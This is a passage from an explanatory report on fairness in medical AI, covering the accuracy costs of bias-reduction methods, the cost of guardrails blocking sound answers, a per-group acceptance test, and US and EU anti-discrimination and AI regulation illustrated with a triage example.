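A larger λ makes the model give up more accuracy for equality. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, tested this on 25 combinations of medical database, outcome and patient characteristic. The outcomes included death in hospital and readmission within 30 days. With few exceptions, stronger penalties for violating equalised odds or equal opportunity made predictions worse for every group.

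Penalties for violating demographic parity had more varied effects. In the readmission model, such a penalty raised the score for ranking patients by risk from 0.66 to 0.69 among Black patients, the group with the lowest score before the penalty. The team also warns that penalties may reduce accuracy more than methods that set a firm limit on unfairness.

The 2022 X-ray study by Zhang and colleagues had similar results. A strong enough penalty eliminated the gaps in sensitivity and false-positive rates between ethnic groups, but the models then ranked patients less well and gave less reliable probabilities. Other methods aimed to help the worst-served group directly, but none did better than training on equal numbers from each group.

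Zhang and colleagues point out that if a model already has the best possible result for its worst-served group, it is easy to equalize results across groups by making the model worse for everyone else. It is much harder to start with an equal model and reach the best possible result for the worst-served group. That is a good reason to improve the worst result first and then look at the gap between groups.

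### Tests on language models

There is less evidence for language models, and it is newer. In their triage audit of May 2026, Young and Matthews wrote that no earlier study had compared several ways of reducing bias in triage by language models or measured how much each reduced accuracy.

The plain fairness instruction in the intensive care study by Zhang and colleagues was a clear case of levelling down. It narrowed the gap in missed deaths between men and women from 8.3 to 7.0 percentage points, which would look like an improvement if reported alone. But the model missed more deaths in both sexes and raised about 37 more false alarms per 1,000 survivors.

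Fairness instructions can also cause wrong diagnoses. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) tested 47 models with prompts that differed by one added sentence. In one example, a model given a neutral sentence about evidence-based reasoning correctly diagnosed silent thyroiditis, a painless inflammation of the thyroid that usually clears up on its own. When the sentence was about diversity, equity and inclusion, the model brought up demographic groups and switched to Hashimoto's thyroiditis, a lasting autoimmune disease. Across the models, the equity sentence could lead them to add patient details that weren't in the case, and a small share of these additions made the answer wrong. This probably happens because texts about equity often mention particular groups, so the sentence makes the model more likely to mention them too.

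Ahsan and Wallace got better results with a narrower instruction, which told two small Gemma models not to make assumptions based on the patient's race. This significantly reduced the effect of race in four of five clinical tests. In the fifth, about cocaine abuse, the instruction overcorrected and made the model more likely to suspect cocaine abuse in white patients. The tests measured how much race affected the answers, not whether the answers were correct, so the instruction's effect on accuracy is unknown.

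The loss of accuracy also varies greatly between training methods with the same aim. The table shows GREEN scores for the models that Bhosale and colleagues compared on chest X-rays. Resampling is the rebalancing described earlier, and reweighting makes errors on smaller groups count more. The adversarial method uses a separately trained classifier to remove information about patients' groups.

| Method | Overall quality | Gap by race | Gap by age |
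| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fairness training | 35.8 | 8.0 | 16.9 |
| Resampling | 34.6 | 15.3 | 16.1 |
| FairLLaVA | 34.3 | 10.0 | 12.3 |
| Reweighting | 24.4 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| Adversarial training | 9.4 | 3.0 | 11.3 |

The adversarial method had the smallest gaps and by far the worst reports. Bhosale and colleagues think it removed medical information along with information about age, sex and race. FairLLaVA is also designed to remove such information, but it trains the classifier alongside the report writer and lost only 1.5 points. A large loss of accuracy may therefore be a flaw of the method rather than an unavoidable result of enforcing fairness.

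Some methods have improved accuracy, as EQPO did in one of the image models described earlier. But developers can't yet choose in advance exactly how much accuracy to give up. *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) describes this as an open challenge for language models. Adjusting a weight such as λ may miss the best compromises between fairness and accuracy, or produce a model optimized for only one of them.

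### Better data instead of a trade

Many researchers argue that fairness costs accuracy only if the developer keeps the same data and model. If a model misses 3% of cancers in one group and 8% in another, better images of the second group might reduce its miss rate to 5%. The gap would shrink from five percentage points to two and overall accuracy would rise, while the first group's miss rate would stay at 3%.

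Some evidence for this comes from medical images. *CheXclusion* (2020) trained X-ray models on three separate collections and on all three combined, and the combined data gave the smallest gaps in sensitivity between patient groups. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared fairness methods on seven image collections, two of them of skin conditions. They counted a method as harmless only if no group did worse than under a carefully tuned ordinary model.

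Most of the specialised methods did no better than the ordinary model. A method that penalised the gap directly made results worse for both groups on five of the seven collections and never improved them for both. The best approach randomly altered the training images, for example by rotating them, to add variety. It met the no-harm standard on all seven collections, although it wasn't designed for fairness.

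On one of the skin image collections, the altered images raised the overall score from 88.4 to 89.1 but widened the gap between younger and older patients from 4.1 to 5.0 points. The gap widened because the better-served group's score rose while the worse-served group's stayed at 84.7. A hospital that judged models by the gap alone would have rejected this model, even though neither group's score fell.

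These results are for image classifiers, and randomly rewording medical notes might not work as well. Tan and colleagues also tested large models that handle both images and text, but only on non-medical pictures. Larger versions were more accurate on average but not consistently fairer, so a hospital can't assume a bigger model will be fairer.

Better data can't remove every conflict between fairness and accuracy. It doesn't help if the labels repeat doctors' mistakes, and some diseases would still be harder to detect in older patients who have several illnesses. When one group really is sicker, enforcing demographic parity reduces accuracy no matter how much data is available.

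Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equality. In the cancer example, a hospital could require the model to detect at least 95% of cancers in each group. The first group already meets this standard at 97%, so only the second would need a change. If better data weren't available, the developer could have the model flag more borderline patients in that group. This would cause more false alarms, but only in the group that gained the extra diagnoses.

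### The cost of blocking answers

A guardrail that blocks harmful answers also blocks some sound ones. The knowledge graph screen that Alber and colleagues tested caught about 92% of harmful content. Suppose a hospital's model produces 10,000 answers, 200 of them harmful, and the screen also flags 5% of the sound answers (an assumed figure). It would block 184 harmful answers and 490 sound ones, and let 16 harmful answers through.

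Only 27% of the flagged answers are harmful, compared with about 80% in the original test, mainly because harmful answers are rare in this example. To reach 80% here, the screen could flag at most 46 of the 9,800 sound answers, or about 0.5%.

Whether the screen is worthwhile depends on what happens to the flagged answers. If the software deletes them, the hospital loses 2.7 sound answers for each harmful one it stops. That may be acceptable if the harmful answers are dangerous and the sound ones are routine, but some of the sound answers may be urgent, such as advice to call an ambulance. If a clinician reviews the flagged answers instead, the sound ones are only delayed, but the 674 reviews take 56 hours at five minutes each.

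The overall rates can also hide unequal treatment. The next table has the same totals, but the screen works less well for a smaller group of patients.

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answers | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Harmful answers stopped | 141 (94%) | 43 (86%) | 184 (92%) |
| Sound answers | 7,350 | 2,450 | 9,800 |
| Sound answers stopped | 294 (4%) | 196 (8%) | 490 (5%) |

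The guardrail blocks sound answers twice as often for patients in the smaller group, and is more than twice as likely to let a harmful answer reach them. This could happen if the knowledge graph had few entries on sickle cell disease, which in the United States mostly affects Black people. So a guardrail meant to stop misinformation can be biased even if the model treats everyone alike.

The hospital could equalise the false alarm rates by making the screen stricter for the larger group, until it also blocked 8% of that group's sound answers. This would block 294 more sound answers without restoring any to patients in the smaller group. Adding the missing medical relations would help those patients directly.

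### An acceptance test

Before a hospital adopts a guardrail, it should check what the guardrail does to each group's care. The no-harm rule used by Tan and colleagues is a good starting point, because it compares each group with its own earlier results instead of only with other groups. A practical version could work like this:

1. Clinicians decide what care each test case needs, without seeing the model's answers. They include any warranted differences between groups.
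2. The hospital sets the largest loss it will accept in any group, such as two percentage points of sensitivity, before it sees any results.
3. Testers run the same cases with and without the guardrail. The version without it should use the best ordinary prompt available, since almost anything looks good beside a badly configured model.
4. For each group, they count missed care (a needed test or treatment that the answer left out) separately from excess care (one the patient didn't need).
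5. They reject the guardrail if the loss in any group could plausibly exceed the limit. Only then do they check whether the gap between groups has narrowed.

Counting missed care and excess care separately matters because accuracy gives both errors the same weight. Suppose a guardrail reduces missed care among 1,000 women from 30 cases to 20 but raises excess care from 50 to 80. Total errors rise from 80 to 100, so accuracy falls. But if one case of missed care does as much harm as ten cases of excess care, total harm falls from the equivalent of 350 cases of excess care to 280.

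The test needs many cases in each group. Suppose the guardrail changes the result in 6% of cases, half for the better and half for the worse, so it does no harm overall. To have an 80% chance of showing, with the usual 95% confidence, that the loss is below two percentage points, the hospital needs about 930 cases per group. With a limit of five points, it would need only about 150. For sensitivity, every case must be a patient who needed the care. If 10% of patients do, the hospital would have to draw on about 9,300 patients per group to meet the two-point limit.

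Testing several groups requires even more cases. With five groups and an 80% chance of passing in each, a harmless guardrail would pass in all five only about a third of the time. About 1,600 cases per group would raise this to 77%, but small groups will often have far fewer. When Bhosale and colleagues checked whether their model preserved real differences in disease, they had 1,381 reports for white patients but only 51 for Hispanic patients. Hospitals could pool cases to get enough, provided they use the same model and settings.

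The final test must also use cases that played no part in choosing the guardrail. One method that Tan and colleagues compared seemed to help both groups in all seven image collections when they tested it on the data used to select models, but on new images it helped both groups in only two of the collections.

A strict no-harm rule can block a good change. If a guardrail prevented 50 missed heart attacks among women but caused one among men, most people would probably accept it, and the margin in step 2 allows for this. The hospital should accept a loss above that margin only if it is unavoidable and makes a larger gain possible elsewhere. If the groups are too small to give a clear result, the hospital shouldn't treat the guardrail as safe. It could run the guardrail in the background, without affecting patients' answers, until it has enough cases to decide.

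## What laws and regulators require

US and European rules prohibit some kinds of discrimination in health care and require some effort to find it, but they don't explicitly require hospitals to test a guardrail separately for each patient group. They also don't set a fairness criterion, a sample size or an acceptable gap between groups. US federal law puts most of the duty on the hospital, while the European Union will put more of it on the company that supplies the system once its postponed rules take effect.

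### The US rule for hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly every US hospital. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued regulations that apply this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The regulations, published online in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, define these tools to include anything a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, automated or not, so they cover both language models and printed kidney formulas.

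Section 92.210 prohibits a hospital from discriminating through its use of these tools. It also creates two continuing duties, quoted in full on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations. The hospital must make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one it finds. Both duties have applied since 1 May 2025.

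What counts as reasonable effort depends on the hospital. When HHS issued the rule, it said it would consider a hospital's size and resources, whether staff used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had disclosed, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools. A large teaching hospital might therefore have to run its own audit, while a small clinic might only have to question the supplier and review some of the tool's answers.

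The wording suits a formula better than a language model. The old kidney formula had an explicit term for race, while a language model reads whole notes. A note about a 67-year-old woman clearly contains her age and sex, but it is less clear that a surname "measures" national origin. A hospital could delete explicit mentions of these traits and argue that it no longer has to examine the tool, even though models can infer race from the remaining text. The general ban would still apply if the tool's advice discriminated.

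Section 92.210 is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 regulations that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The HHS notice in the Federal Register (2026) doesn't list § 92.210 among the affected provisions.

Enforcement is much less certain. In 2025 the American College of Radiology warned that HHS's intentions had become unclear after the department reorganised and took down several online compliance guides. There seem to be no public enforcement cases under § 92.210 so far.

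### Bias that nobody intended

A practice has a disparate impact if it applies to everyone but harms one group more than another. Most bias in language models is of this kind, at least for a hospital, because nobody there chose it.

HHS used to treat some disparate impacts as violations of Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to abandon this approach wherever possible. In July 2026 HHS announced that it would enforce Title VI only against intentional discrimination, though it would still consider statistical gaps as evidence of intent.

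Suppose an audit finds that a model recommends strong pain relief for 60% of white patients and 50% of Black patients with the same fractures. Under the old regulations, that gap could support a case even if nobody meant to cause it. Now HHS would also need evidence that someone intended to treat Black patients differently. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, this leaves patients effectively without recourse under that law.

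The change doesn't amend § 92.210 or affect the separate laws on sex, age and disability discrimination. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so HHS may well interpret the two the same way.

HHS argues that liability for statistical gaps encouraged hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, objected to a similar Justice Department rule, arguing that it would make discriminatory effects in health care harder to identify, prevent and remedy.

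If a hospital made a language model recommend scans at equal rates for groups with different rates of disease, sick people would miss scans. But a language model can also cause thousands of patients to be undertreated without anyone intending it, and a rule that covers only intentional harm will usually miss this.

A counterfactual audit avoids much of the conflict because it compares two versions of one patient rather than two groups. A guardrail that gives both versions the same advice treats patients as individuals, as HHS says it wants. A guardrail that sets a different threshold for each race is legally riskier because it deliberately treats patients differently, even if the aim is to correct an error.

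### What suppliers have to disclose

To comply with § 92.210, a hospital needs to know what goes into its tools. Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required makers of certified health record software to supply some of this information. Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reports that one aim of the rule was to let clinicians assess algorithms for fairness, and that certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals.

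Makers of certified software had to disclose 31 facts, often called a model card, about each predictive tool they supplied with it. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data it was trained on and how well it performed. The makers also had to manage each tool's risks. The rule applied only to tools that came with certified software, so it never covered a chatbot that a doctor opened on a phone.

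The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that runs the certification programme, has withdrawn both requirements. It published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026, but the duties formally remain until the rule takes effect on 28 December. In other respects, HTI-5 is milder than the December 2025 proposal. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) reports that ONC had planned to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria, but it ultimately dropped 14.

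Nonalgorithmic describes three reasons ONC gave for dropping the model card. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened it while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the non-discrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some pointed out that the card's main readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software, not clinicians.

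ONC's third reason is the weakest. The non-discrimination rule requires hospitals to find out which tools use race, sex or age, and the model card was one of the few ways to do so without relying on the supplier's goodwill. Hospitals can still use their contracts to demand the same 31 facts, both initially and with each update, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have little bargaining power.

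Records from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance, show why people need to check the AI's decisions. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The records became public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them.

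### Which models the FDA treats as devices

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some decision support that meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart tracings.
- It works from ordinary medical information, such as notes, test results and guidelines.
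- It advises health professionals, not patients.
- It lets the professional review the basis for the advice independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

A model that writes X-ray reports fails the first condition, so it is a device. One that answers a doctor's question from cited guidelines probably qualifies for the exemption. A symptom checker for patients doesn't qualify, although the FDA often chooses not to regulate low-risk products. A general chatbot usually avoids review because its maker doesn't market it for diagnosis, even if many people use it for that.

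In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software for urgent decisions, such as triage, as a medical device because staff have no time to review its reasoning. The agency relaxed parts of that guidance in January 2026, including for some tools that give a single recommendation.

The exemption depends heavily on whether the professional can see why the software gave its advice. Language models don't reliably show this, because their explanations can leave out the sentence or descriptor that changed the answer. Nonalgorithmic notes that many tools inside health records fall outside FDA review, which leaves the non-discrimination rule as their only federal safeguard.

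### State laws and the dispute over truthful models

Colorado passed the broadest state law on the subject in 2024. As enacted, it required developers and users of high-risk AI, including in health care, to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". It defined this as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of characteristics such as race, sex, age, disability or limited English. Amid heavy opposition, legislators later postponed the law's start date from February to June 2026. Hospitals there should therefore check the current text.

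Texas has a narrower rule, in force since January 2026. It prohibits using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent.

The Trump administration argues that laws like Colorado's can make AI less truthful. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. The order could affect the choice of model at a veterans' hospital, which is federal, but not at a private hospital. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but a second order, in December 2025, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It singled out Colorado's law on the ground that a model might have to give false results to avoid affecting groups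 differently.

In medicine, the argument is correct for some differences and wrong for others. A model that denied that lupus is much more common in women would be less truthful and less useful, and some instructions to avoid bias have made models more likely to make this kind of error.

A model that recommends weaker pain relief for a Black patient than for other patients with the same fracture may only be repeating past undertreatment. Correcting this makes the model's advice more accurate.

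Colorado's definition covered only *unlawful* differences, so it didn't require identical advice for everyone. The administration's argument about how companies might respond is stronger, because a developer that doesn't know which differences a court will accept is safest suppressing them all, including the ones patients need. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by stating that a difference is acceptable if clinical evidence supports it, and by letting hospitals rely on a published list of warranted differences.

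A duty to be truthful has a similar gap, because somebody has to decide what is true. Official sources can't always settle that, as the CDC's altered page on vaccines and autism shows.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. The Act lists some medical uses as high-risk, including emergency patient triage, and the duties for these now begin on 2 December 2027. It also classes AI as high-risk in medical devices that need an independent safety check before sale, which include most software that guides diagnosis or treatment. The duties for these devices begin on 2 August 2028.

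Article 10 requires the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people it will serve and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The supplier must look for biases that could harm health or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. It may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias only if no other data would work, and under strict safeguards.

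This requirement is more specific than the American "reasonable efforts" standard, and it applies before the system reaches a hospital. Companies that build products on another developer's language model will find it hard to meet. A company that adapts a general model for triage can examine its own 20,000 training cases but not the trillions of words the original developer used. It could still test the finished product for bias, which may reveal more than inspecting the text would.

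Hospitals that use a high-risk system will also have to monitor how it works, report serious incidents and assign trained people to oversee it. Before using a triage system, a public hospital will have to assess which groups the system could harm and plan what staff will do if that happens.

Other European laws apply in the meantime. The medical device rules require clinical evidence and monitoring after sale, though they don't explicitly require equal performance across groups. Data protection law limits fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. A directive from 2000 bans racial discrimination in health care. The ban includes practices that look neutral but put an ethnic group at a disadvantage, unless they are objectively justified. Unlike the new US Title VI rule, the directive doesn't depend on intent.

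### A triage assistant and a homeless patient

Suppose a hospital's triage assistant tells staff that a man with chest tightness needs an ECG within ten minutes. When the only change to the case is that he is homeless, it suggests that he wait. His homelessness would justify arranging a bed for him to recover in, but not lowering his urgency level. The next table shows which laws would cover him.

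| Law | Does it protect him as a homeless person? | Who has the duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 1557 (US) | No, but it covers disability, race, sex and age | Hospital |
| Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (US) | Yes, like anyone who comes to an emergency department | Hospital |
| Rhode Island and Illinois laws on homelessness | Yes, in emergency care | Hospital |
| AI Act (EU, from December 2027) | Partly, through its duties on risks to health and fundamental rights | Supplier and hospital |

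In the United States, § 92.210 requires the hospital to look for discrimination by race, sex, age or disability, but not by housing status. An audit of only these groups could miss this fault, though it might find it indirectly because many homeless people have a disability or a mental illness. If the assistant rated the patient as less urgent because of a psychiatric diagnosis in his record, Section 1557 would apply. In the EU, the supplier would have to look for risks to his health before selling the system, and the hospital would have to watch for them afterwards.

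An American hospital has to act once it finds the problem. The emergency treatment law of 1986 requires a proper screening examination for everyone who comes to an emergency department, and courts generally ask whether the hospital gave the patient the same screening as others with similar symptoms. Most courts don't require proof of a bad motive. The hospital should stop using the assistant's ratings for affected patients until it has fixed the fault, and check whether earlier patients were harmed. If the fault also involves a protected ground such as disability, HHS can order remedies, including for former patients.

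Liability depends mainly on whether the delay injured him. If he had a heart attack while he waited, he could sue the hospital under the emergency treatment law, and sue both the hospital and its staff for negligence. Following the software's advice wouldn't normally excuse them if a competent nurse would have ordered the ECG. A claim against the developer is less certain, because US courts haven't settled when software counts as a product in liability law. The hospital's contract may let it recover money from the developer, but he could still sue the hospital.

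A new European directive will give patients a clearer claim against the supplier by making software companies liable for injuries from defective products without proof of negligence. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The patient would still have to show that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the injury, although courts can presume some of this when the technology is too complex for the patient to prove it.

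A homeless patient who came to no harm from the assistant's bad advice would have little to sue over under most of these laws, even if the assistant had given the same advice about hundreds of other homeless patients. Only the hospital or a regulator would be likely to see that pattern, and only if one of them had kept records of patients' housing and the assistant's ratings.
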